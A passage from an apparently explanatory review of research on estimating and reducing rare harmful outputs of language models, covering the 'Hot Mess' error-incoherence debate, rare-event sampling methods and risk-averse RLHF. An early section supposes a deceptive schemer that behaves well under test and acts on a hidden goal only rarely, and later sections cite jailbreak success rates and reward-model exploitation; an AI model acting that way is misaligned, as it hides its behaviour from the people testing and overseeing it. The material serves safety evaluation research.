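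The paper's open-ended safety questions have this problem because removing the answer options left no target. The researchers instead used a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how far the 30 answers to each question lay from their average. This spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning, but it measures differences in content and wording, not in harm. Thirty refusals that give different reasons would have a much larger spread than 30 near-copies of one dangerous answer. Since bias is undefined without a target, these results can't show what share of the error comes from variance.

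RobertM also complains that the paper more or less rules out deceptive schemers by assumption, meaning models that hide a harmful goal and behave well until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test. If it behaves well throughout the test, the only errors to measure are its ordinary mistakes, which could well be inconsistent. A model that pursued a fixed goal on one run in 100, chosen at random to avoid attention, would also have an error incoherence of 99%.

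Consistent failures don't show that a model has a goal, either. RobertM observes that a broken model that gives the same output to every input would count as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees. Model B might always answer its one bad prompt harmfully just because the prompt uses a slang term that safety training missed. In the optimiser experiment, the smallest models missed the target because they could not do the task, and RobertM distinguishes this inability from a tendency to aim at something else.

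The two also disagree about how reassuring a high share of variance should be. RobertM imagines a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why anyone should feel reassured. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would not be consistent between copies or over time. That is a fair point about harms that need many copies to work together for weeks, but it matters much less for harms that a single bad answer or action can cause, which are most of the harms that repeated sampling measures.

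Part of the dispute was about the word "coherence". In a reply on LessWrong, one of the paper's authors agreed that it had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, a later LessWrong post, uses the more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, the conference that published it, uses "error incoherence".

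Even by the team's own account, consistent failures would remain a problem. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect greater capability to shrink the first gap along with the variance, but not the second, since a more capable model would only get better at the wrong task. They believe their test tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, so the experiments don't show how large it is in practice. This is why they conclude that research on badly chosen training objectives has become relatively more important.

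Inconsistent failures can also have several causes. *The "Hot Mess" Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, describes three. A model may lose track of a safety instruction it read much earlier, act without looking for information that would have revealed a danger, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The post proposes two tests to tell these apart. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the failure, the model had lost track of it. If giving the model an explicit way to request more information prevents the failure, the model had not been looking for it. The post attributes any failure that neither change prevents to a problem with the model's values.

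The post predicts that the first cause explains most of the inconsistency, but reports no experiment. Its categories also don't match the split between bias and variance, since a model that never checks before acting could fail the same way on every run. The proposed tests would still reveal more about causes than error incoherence can, because they change one thing at a time and check whether the failure goes away.

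## Can rare harmful outputs be estimated from an affordable number of samples?

All three views depend on p, the chance that one answer to a prompt is harmful, and a small p is expensive to measure. Suppose a tester draws n answers and none is harmful. To find how large p could still be, the tester can look for the value at which n harmless answers in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

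If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, n harmless answers in a row rule out a p above about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for 300 answers and 0.03% for 10,000.

Plain sampling gives almost no information about probabilities below the limit of 3/n, where n is the number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if an output's probability is far below 1/n, its measured frequency is nearly always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Pooling samples across prompts lowers the limit only for the average harm rate. If 313 prompts gave 10,000 harmless answers each, the harm rate over those prompts would be below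 about one in a million, but any single prompt could still have a 0.0003 probability of producing a harmful answer. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A few harmful answers are not enough to estimate p precisely. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about 100 harmful answers, or about a million answers in all if p is 0.0001. For 313 prompts, that is 313 million answers, which would cost up to about $31,000 at the prices Broadwater paid, and much more for a large model.

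### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different model that gives harmful ones more often, and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the model under test. If a harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the less safe version as from the original, it counts as one two-thousandth of a harmful answer. For k answers y_1 to y_k from the less safe version, the estimate is

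p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(x, y_i) · P_original(y_i | x) / P_less safe(y_i | x)

An answer's weight is the probability that the original model produces it, divided by the probability that the less safe version does. Software can compute both probabilities by multiplying the ones each model gives for the answer's tokens. The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe version could produce every harmful answer that the original could.

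In an idealised case, p is 0.0001 and the tester can afford 500 samples. Plain sampling finds nothing harmful 95% of the time, and otherwise gives an estimate of at least 0.002, which is 20 times too high. Its standard error is 4.5 times p. Now suppose the less safe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of the 500 samples will be harmful, and the standard error is

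0.0005 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.000009

or about 9% of p. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to do as well, so the saving is 2,500-fold.

Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method. The reduction was not larger mainly because real weights are far from equal. The weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000, and a few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate. The least safe version of the model is therefore not the best one to sample from, since its answers may differ greatly from the original's. The researchers compared candidate versions on a tenth of the prompts and kept the one with the lowest expected error.

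They checked the method on the five small open-weight models and 313 requests from their experiment with 10,000 plain samples per prompt. Estimates from 1,000 importance samples generally agreed with the frequencies among those plain samples. In a separate test with leading questions, the method's advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery than for invented facts, which were more common, as should happen with a method for rare events.

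But the check left out every prompt that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which was 73% of the prompts for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Testers need the method most for these prompts. Plain samples are also a poor standard for checking estimates near the low end of the range. A prompt with a p of 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and if it does, the measured frequency is at least ten times too high.

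Some of the estimates are far too small to test with 10,000 samples. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's p at 5 × 10^−12. At that rate, plain sampling would need 200 billion answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on the same request was exactly 0, which can't be correct because the softmax function gives every token some probability.

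These numbers matter little because rewording the request has a much larger effect. Phi-4's estimated p for the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher than for the original wording.

A more serious weakness is that an estimate can be too low and still look precise. Suppose half of p in the idealised case comes from a second kind of harmful answer, which the less safe version gives only once in 10,000 tries. In 95% of runs, the 500 samples will include none of these answers, and the tester will report a p of about 0.00005, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 9%. In most of the other runs, a single answer of the second kind will have a weight of 0.5 and add 0.001 to the estimate, ten times p. These occasional large overestimates make the average over many runs correct, even though nearly every run is too low.

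Judge errors also affect the estimate, because the formula estimates the chance that the judge flags an answer, whether or not the answer is harmful. Refusals are more likely from the original model than from the less safe version, so their average weight is above 1. Mislabelling one refusal as harmful among 500 samples adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the p of the idealised case.

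The method requires access to the model's trained parameters. Angell and colleagues show that the formula extends to models that write out their reasoning before answering, but they haven't tested it on one. Long chains of reasoning would probably make the weights of the answers even more uneven.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model. Software runs both versions side by side and, at each token, mixes their logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities):

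mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit

At α = 0 the mixture is the less safe version, and at α = 1 it is the original. Between these values, harmful answers are common enough that their rate can be measured with few samples. In experiments with this method, once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. Fitting that line and extending it to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original's harm rate.

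The softmax formula makes a straight line plausible. In the toy case with two possible first tokens, the refusing token's logit was 5.8 higher than the harmful one's, so p was 0.30%. As α changes, the gap between the logits changes linearly, and so does the logarithm of the odds. When p is small, the logarithm of the odds nearly equals the logarithm of p. If the harmful token's logit is 2.2 higher in the less safe version, the mixture gives a harmful answer 6.9% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1.5% at α = 0.8. A line through the logarithms of these rates predicts 0.32% at α = 1, close to the true 0.30%. Real answers involve many tokens, though, and their rates may not follow a straight line.

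The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using 200 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100,000 answers to each. Among the prompts that got no compliant answer in 100 tries, they checked whether the estimates could identify those that got at least one in 100,000. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

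This tests whether the estimates rank prompts correctly, not whether their values are right. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would be the same, but a developer would expect ten times too many harmful answers in use. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers drew the importance samples from the less safe version without the selection step that Angell and colleagues used to reduce the error.

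Another objection is that the less safe version may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives out dangerous instructions once in a million answers and encourages self-harm once in 100,000, while the less safe version often gives out dangerous instructions but hardly ever encourages self-harm. As a tester moves along the path, only the instructions become common enough to measure. The line then gives an estimate for p of about one in a million, when the true figure is 11 in a million.

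Importance sampling has the same weakness, but its estimates are correct on average over many runs. Extrapolation has no such guarantee, so more samples would make a wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. A tester could look for this problem on prompts where plain sampling finds harmful answers, by checking whether the less safe version gives the same kinds of harmful answers.

### Extrapolating from counts over many prompts

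A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can't use either of these methods, but can still extrapolate from how harmful answers are spread over many prompts. The beta-binomial fit assumes that the prompts' values of p follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). The chance that c of K answers to a prompt are harmful is then

P(c) = C(K, c) · B(a + c, b + K − c) / B(a, b)

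where C(K, c) is the number of ways to choose c answers out of K and B is a standard function, the beta function. Software finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The at-least-one-in-k rate follows as

R_k = 1 − [b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the harm rate is 1%, the same as for model A (the same small risk on every prompt) and model B (one prompt in 100 that always fails). The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer lies between theirs:

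| Tries per prompt | Model A | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

The parameter a controls how the beta column grows. When the number of tries k is large, the share of prompts that have not yet failed falls roughly as k^(−a), so with a = 0.1 each tenfold increase in k reduces that share by about a fifth.

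A simpler approach would put each prompt's measured frequency c/K into 1 − (1 − p)^k in place of p. This treats every prompt with no harmful answers in the sample as having p = 0. If a tester draws 20 answers per prompt from model A, 82% of prompts will produce no harmful answers, so the prediction for 100 tries will be about 18% instead of 63%. The beta-binomial fit avoids this error because it allows for prompts that have a small p but happened to produce no harmful answers.

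*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compares the two approaches. From 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, the researchers predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points with a version of the beta-binomial fit and 12.04 points with the raw frequencies. But these were attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in each of the 12 combinations tested. The result is therefore weak evidence about plain requests, where most prompts may still produce no harm after 1,000 tries.

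*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares the beta-binomial fit with the more common method of fitting a straight line to R_k on logarithmic axes. The points used to fit the line all come from the same answers, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less precise than others. At small k, the curve also depends mostly on the prompts that fail easily, while at large k its shape depends on the resistant ones. With 10,000 samples in total, the beta-binomial predictions were much closer than the straight line's to the results from 10,000 samples per problem.

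Kazdan and colleagues also suggest spending more of the sampling budget on prompts that have shown few or no successes. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 hardly matters for k = 1,000 tries, since the prompt will almost certainly succeed at least once either way. By their formula, the most useful prompts to sample are those with p near 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 here. On their real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of this strategy from the benefit of the fit, but the strategy did well in simulations with a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

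The fitted Beta(a, b) distribution also gives an estimate for a single prompt. If c of its K sampled answers were harmful, the estimate is (a + c)/(a + b + K). With Beta(0.1, 9.9) and no harmful answers in 100, this is about 0.0009, whereas the 3/n rule only shows that p is probably below 0.03. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that this prompt's harm rate follows the same distribution as the others'.

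That assumption is hard to test where it matters most. For example, two models might each be tested on 200 prompts, 20 of which have a p of 0.01. The other 180 have a p of 0 in the first model and 0.00001 in the second. If a tester draws 100 answers per prompt, those 180 prompts will usually produce no harmful answers in either model, so the test won't distinguish the models. With 100,000 answers per prompt, though, 10% of the first model's prompts would produce at least one harmful answer, compared with about 67% of the second's.

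Any beta curve implies that every prompt will fail if sampled enough times, so the fit may badly overestimate R_k at large k if some prompts never fail. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which applies beta distributions to mathematics and coding tasks, adds a ceiling on the share of problems that a model can ever solve. A similar ceiling for harm would allow for such prompts. But a few hundred answers per prompt are too few to estimate it, because a p of 0 and a p of one in a million will almost always give the same data.

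The fit, like the formula for R_k, doesn't apply to a user who changes the request after each refusal. The fitted curve also describes only one set of prompts, so it may be wrong for other kinds of requests.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

Harmful outputs can be rare in use because a prompt seldom gets a harmful answer, or because people seldom send the prompts that do. Ten thousand answers to one prompt provide no information about how often people send such prompts. This second cause may matter more, since rewording a prompt can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

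In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest p among many future prompts from a much smaller test set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimate p for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of each prompt's rarity to −log(−log p). The line implies that −log p for the highest-p prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

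For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts gives 2.7 and then 1.8, so the forecast p for the worst prompt in 100,000 is about 0.017. The highest p among the first 1,000 prompts would be only about 0.0001.

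Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on prompts for information about dangerous substances, using four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the prompts.

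The remaining errors can be very large. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of this error is unavoidable because the worst of 90,000 prompts depends partly on chance. But a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled.

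To save computing time, most of these experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word within it. This measure is narrower than p because a model can express the same harmful information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

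The better estimates of p from importance sampling could replace these substitutes. Angell and colleagues tried something similar with 7,725 rewordings of their requests. They estimated p for 30% of them, the test prompts, and used these values to predict how often the highest p in a group of the remaining prompts would exceed a given level. If F is the share of test prompts with p at or below that level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the remaining prompts resembled the test prompts much more closely than new requests in real use would.

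Both studies assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt their requests to the model or put it to new uses. Their largest test also covered only three orders of magnitude, and extending the line to billions of requests would require several more.

Wu and Hilton study a simplified version of the rare-prompt problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model will output one particular token when prompts are generated at random by a precise rule. The models always output the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They were tiny, with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton ran over 4 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the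 model.

They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for prompts likely to produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored those prompts. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how much of that distribution would produce the token. The best version of activation extrapolation splits each set of internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so 65,000 real sets yield over 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

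However, search methods fail when a harmful behaviour's trigger is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody could find a prompt that leads to one chosen output, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating all outputs as equally likely. A harmful behaviour could have a trigger that is just as hard to find. This is the main reason to keep working on activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find the trigger, even though it currently performs worse.

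How to score such estimates is a problem of its own. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

penalty = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so each method's results were first adjusted using the known true values. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those values in a real application. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

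Which method performs best depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six one-in-ten events in a row. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, it performed better than the older methods on two of the three models and nearly tied for first on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that bias.

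These rankings are less certain for the rarest events. At a probability of 10^−9, 4 billion prompts contain only about four cases, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. The results also concern single tokens from tiny models, so they are evidence about the methods rather than about harmful answers from real assistants.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | How it can fail |
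|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Answers | Independent tries with the same p | Gives zero when p is far below 1/n |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe version | The less safe version often gives every kind of harmful answer that the original gives | Usually too low, but looks precise |
| Logit path extrapolation | Logits from both versions | The logarithm of the harm rate follows a straight line | The line bends, or misses a kind of harm |
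| Beta-binomial fit | Answers to many prompts | The values of p follow a beta curve | Wrong at large k if the curve is wrong near zero |
| Extreme-value forecast | An estimate of p for many prompts | Future prompts resemble the test prompts | Occasional very large errors |
| Low-probability estimation | The model's internal values or gradients, and an exact rule for generating prompts | The search finds the triggers, or the fitted distribution is right | Gives zero if the search fails, and a biased value if the distribution is wrong |

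Outside testers of a commercial model usually see only its answers, so they can use only plain sampling, the beta-binomial fit and an extreme-value forecast based on repeated answers. The developer can use every method in the table, and may already have less safe versions of the model from earlier stages of training. Estimates of the rarest harmful outputs will therefore tend to come from the developer, and outsiders will find them hard to check.

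Developers could make such estimates more credible by testing a few directly. If importance sampling puts p at 0.00001 for a prompt, a million ordinary samples should include about ten harmful answers. That p is a tenth of the lowest that Angell and colleagues' 10,000 samples could be expected to reveal. At Broadwater's prices, a million samples would cost less than $100 per prompt, so a developer could check several dozen such estimates. People could also read the harmful answers to see whether they are the kinds that the less safe version gives.

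## Can training lower the tail without merely lowering the average?

Any training that makes a model less harmful on average will probably make its worst answers rarer too, so a smaller tail is weak evidence that a method reduces the tail beyond lowering the average. A better test is whether the method leaves a smaller tail than ordinary training that reaches the same average harm.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a severity of 1, 20% have a severity of 0.2, and the rest are harmless. A developer could lower the mean severity from 0.05 to 0.04 by making all harmful answers a fifth less common, or by replacing only the most severe ones with harmless answers:

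| | Original model | All harmful answers a fifth less common | Severe answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean severity of the worst 1% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

A method passes the test only if it produces the results in the right-hand column. No method could pass if the answers were pooled and labeled yes or no, because the harm rate would then determine the tail average. The test therefore needs either graded scores or a tail computed over prompts.

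Researchers rarely test directly whether training lowers the tail without merely lowering the average. Most report average reward, using a model that gives each answer a single score. In some experiments that score measures toxicity, so average reward is a fair stand-in for average harm. In others it combines safety with helpfulness and general quality, so two models with the same average reward could differ in average harm.

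### Why ordinary training corrects rare answers so slowly

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat models, software samples answers from the model and scores them with a reward model. It then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters in the direction

E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log P(y | x)]

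where r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable.

The average covers answers that the model itself produces. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training therefore directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when that answer is sampled. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other answers become more probable or the model generalises from similar bad answers.

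The toy case with two possible first tokens shows how much this slows training. Give the refusing token a reward of 1 and the harmful one a reward of 0. On average, each step raises the refusing token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p) and lowers the harmful token's logit by the same amount, so

rate of change of log odds = −2p(1 − p)

When p is small, 1/p grows at a steady rate during training. Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises 1/p by 90, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises 1/p by 900, so each further tenfold reduction in harm takes about ten times as much training as the one before.

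Sampling makes progress uneven as well as slow. If p is 0.001 and each training step uses 128 answers, 88% of steps include no harmful answer. In the toy case, every answer in such a step has the same reward, so r − b is 0 for all of them and the step changes nothing.

### The average objective and the tail objective

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which helps to keep the text fluent. With β for the strength of the penalty and P_ref for the starting model's probabilities, the penalised reward is

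G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

Ordinary training maximises its average over prompts and answers:

E_x E_y [G(x, y)]

The tail objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, replaces the inner average with the tail average for each prompt:

E_x [CVaR_α(G(x, Y))]

Lower values are worse here, so the tail is the fraction α of answers with the lowest penalised reward. At α = 1, the two objectives are the same.

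Ranking answers is awkward inside a training loop, so Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − G)₊] }

where (η − G)₊ is the shortfall of an answer below the threshold η, and 0 for answers above it. For a model that scores −1 on 10% of its answers and 0 on the rest, the best threshold at α = 0.2 is 0. The formula then gives 0 − (1/0.2) × 0.1 = −0.5, which matches the average of the worst fifth.

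This objective gives each answer in the tail 1/α times as much weight, but it cannot correct harmful answers that are never sampled. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and α is 5%, harmful answers make up only 0.2% of the tail. If each training step uses 128 answers, nearly 99% of steps include no harmful ones.

### Training on the worst answers in each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted the tail objective to RLHF in work first presented in 2024. Their method, RA-RLHF, works as follows:

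1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it already produces some good answers.
2. Draw a batch of 128 prompts, generate one continuation for each, and score them all.
3. For the first 30 steps, train on the whole batch.
4. Over the following steps, gradually drop the highest-scoring continuations until only the worst fraction α remains.
5. Continue to the end of training on that fraction alone.

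In the film-review experiment, α was 40%. Training took 194 steps and, from about step 185, used only the 52 worst continuations in each batch. Including better continuations before then matters because a model that trains only on failures has no good answers to learn from.

The researchers used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxicity. For two of these experiments the paper reports average reward, tail reward and perplexity together, each from a single training run:

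| | Average reward | Tail reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J, ordinary RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J, RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2, ordinary RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2, RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

Higher rewards are better. Perplexity measures how improbable a fixed piece of human text is under the model, so lower is better. RA-RLHF raised perplexity by 4% to 5%.

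The tail improved by more than the average, but the average improved too, so these results don't compare the methods at equal averages. The paper's other figures allow a rough comparison of that kind. On film reviews, ordinary RLHF raised the fine-tuned starting model's average reward by 0.90 and its tail reward by 0.96. If further ordinary training had kept to that ratio, its tail reward would have been about −1.26 when its average matched RA-RLHF's, compared with −1.11 for RA-RLHF. On the toxicity task, the same calculation gives 2.75 for ordinary training, compared with 2.83 for RA-RLHF.

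Those remaining gains of 0.15 and 0.08 are in the right direction but too small to rely on, given how much the tail reward varied between training seeds. On the toxicity task, its standard deviation across three seeds was 0.05 to 0.08. For GPT-2 on film reviews, it was 0.37 with ordinary RLHF and 0.51 with RA-RLHF.

The "tail" in this table is taken over prompts, not over repeated answers to the same prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the rewards of continuations to the most negative or toxic prompts. The training works the same way, since each batch has one continuation per prompt and the worst continuations will mostly follow prompts of this kind.

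The film-review rewards measure sentiment, which isn't really the same as harm either. One test prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic", which scored high but makes little sense in that review.

Making the method more aggressive by lowering α seems to reduce fluency. With α at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward on film reviews was 1.57, 1.74 and 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore raised the average reward by only 0.02. It might still have improved the tail, but the comparison includes only the average reward.

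### A model with an adjustable tail

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each value of α. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that trains one model for a range of α values, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining it.

At each training step, the software draws a batch of prompts and a random α for each. It samples several answers to each prompt from the model with that α as an extra input. A small network predicts the threshold η for the prompt and α, and each answer then gets the utility

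u = η − (1/α) (η − G)₊

Training adjusts the threshold network and the language model together to increase the average utility. All answers above the threshold have the same utility, while below it, each one-point drop in reward lowers an answer's utility by 1/α points.

To make α an input, the researchers added five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A small network uses α to set the weights for mixing these adjustments. In Pythia-70M, the main test model, this added about 1% to the parameters and about 8% to the training time. The researchers also tried Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the figures below are for Pythia-70M, whose 70 million parameters make it tiny by current standards.

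The researchers trained one model at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. On a safety task covering 19 kinds of harm, its tail averages at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were 8.54, 8.71, 9.08 and 9.19, compared with 8.58, 8.73, 9.10 and 9.21 for separate RA-RLHF models trained for each of those values. One adjustable model can therefore nearly match several specialised ones. These figures can't show whether its tail improved at a fixed average, though, because the model's setting apparently changes along with the part of the distribution being measured.

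The paper's RA-RLHF baselines come closer to the right test, since each is one fixed model measured at several fractions. These are their scores on the safety task, where higher means less harmful:

| α used in training | Mean of the worst 20% | Mean of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

The models trained at 0.1 and 0.7 have almost the same mean over the worst 80% of answers, but the 0.1 model is three points better on the worst 20%. The standard deviations across seeds are only about 0.2. If these figures are right, they are good evidence that training on a smaller tail can do more than lower average harm.

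The average over all answers, not just the worst 80%, probably favours the model trained at 0.7. Its answers between the 20% and 80% marks average about 10.4, against 9.4 for the model trained at 0.1, so its best answers are likely to score higher too. Even so, training at 0.1 would have to lower the average a lot to offset its gain in the tail.

A more serious doubt is that the numbers don't fit together. On the film-review task, the score is the probability that a text is positive, so it can't exceed 1. The model trained at 0.9 has a reported mean of 0.69 on its worst 60% of answers and 0.89 on its worst 80%. If both figures described the same set of answers, those between the two marks would have to average

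(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69) / 0.2 = 1.49

In several rows for the safety task, the mean also fails to rise with each better slice of answers, as it must. The researchers may have measured each fraction on separate runs, in which case chance could explain some of the mismatch, or the table may contain errors. Comparisons within a single column, such as the three-point gap, are safer, but that result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

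On film reviews, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the mean of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the mean of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so the size of this trade-off is very uncertain. On the toxicity task there was almost no trade-off. The model trained at 0.1 scored −0.105 on the worst 20%, compared with −0.238 for the model trained at 0.7, and their scores on the worst 80% were nearly equal (−0.086 and −0.084, respectively).

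The main comparisons don't include an ordinary RLHF model or a measure of fluency. Liu and colleagues checked some answers with a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model used to train it. On the safety task, that judge preferred the specialised RA-RLHF models over the adjustable one 52% to 56% of the time. This supports the claim that the two kinds of model perform similarly, but a win rate doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a catastrophic answer.

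### Training on deliberately sampled bad answers

Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem with RePULSe, which trains a second language model, the proposal, to write the bad answers that the main model might give. This resembles importance sampling from a less safe version of the main model, except that RePULSe then trains the main model to avoid the sampled answers.

The proposal aims at the distribution

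P_target(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · e^(−γ r(x, y))

where γ sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of −5, while every other answer has a reward of 5. With γ = 1, the harmful answer gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the others, and makes up 69% of the target distribution. An answer that is bad but almost impossible for the main model still gets little weight, so training concentrates on the failures that are most likely to occur.

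Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample answers from the main model and compute the ordinary REINFORCE update.
2. Sample answers from the proposal, and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the proposal.
3. Add an update that makes these weighted answers less probable under the main model.
4. Train the proposal further, because the target changes whenever the main model does.

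With w for the strength of the extra term, the whole update is

E_model[(r − b) ∇ log P(y | x)] − w · E_target[∇ log P(y | x)]

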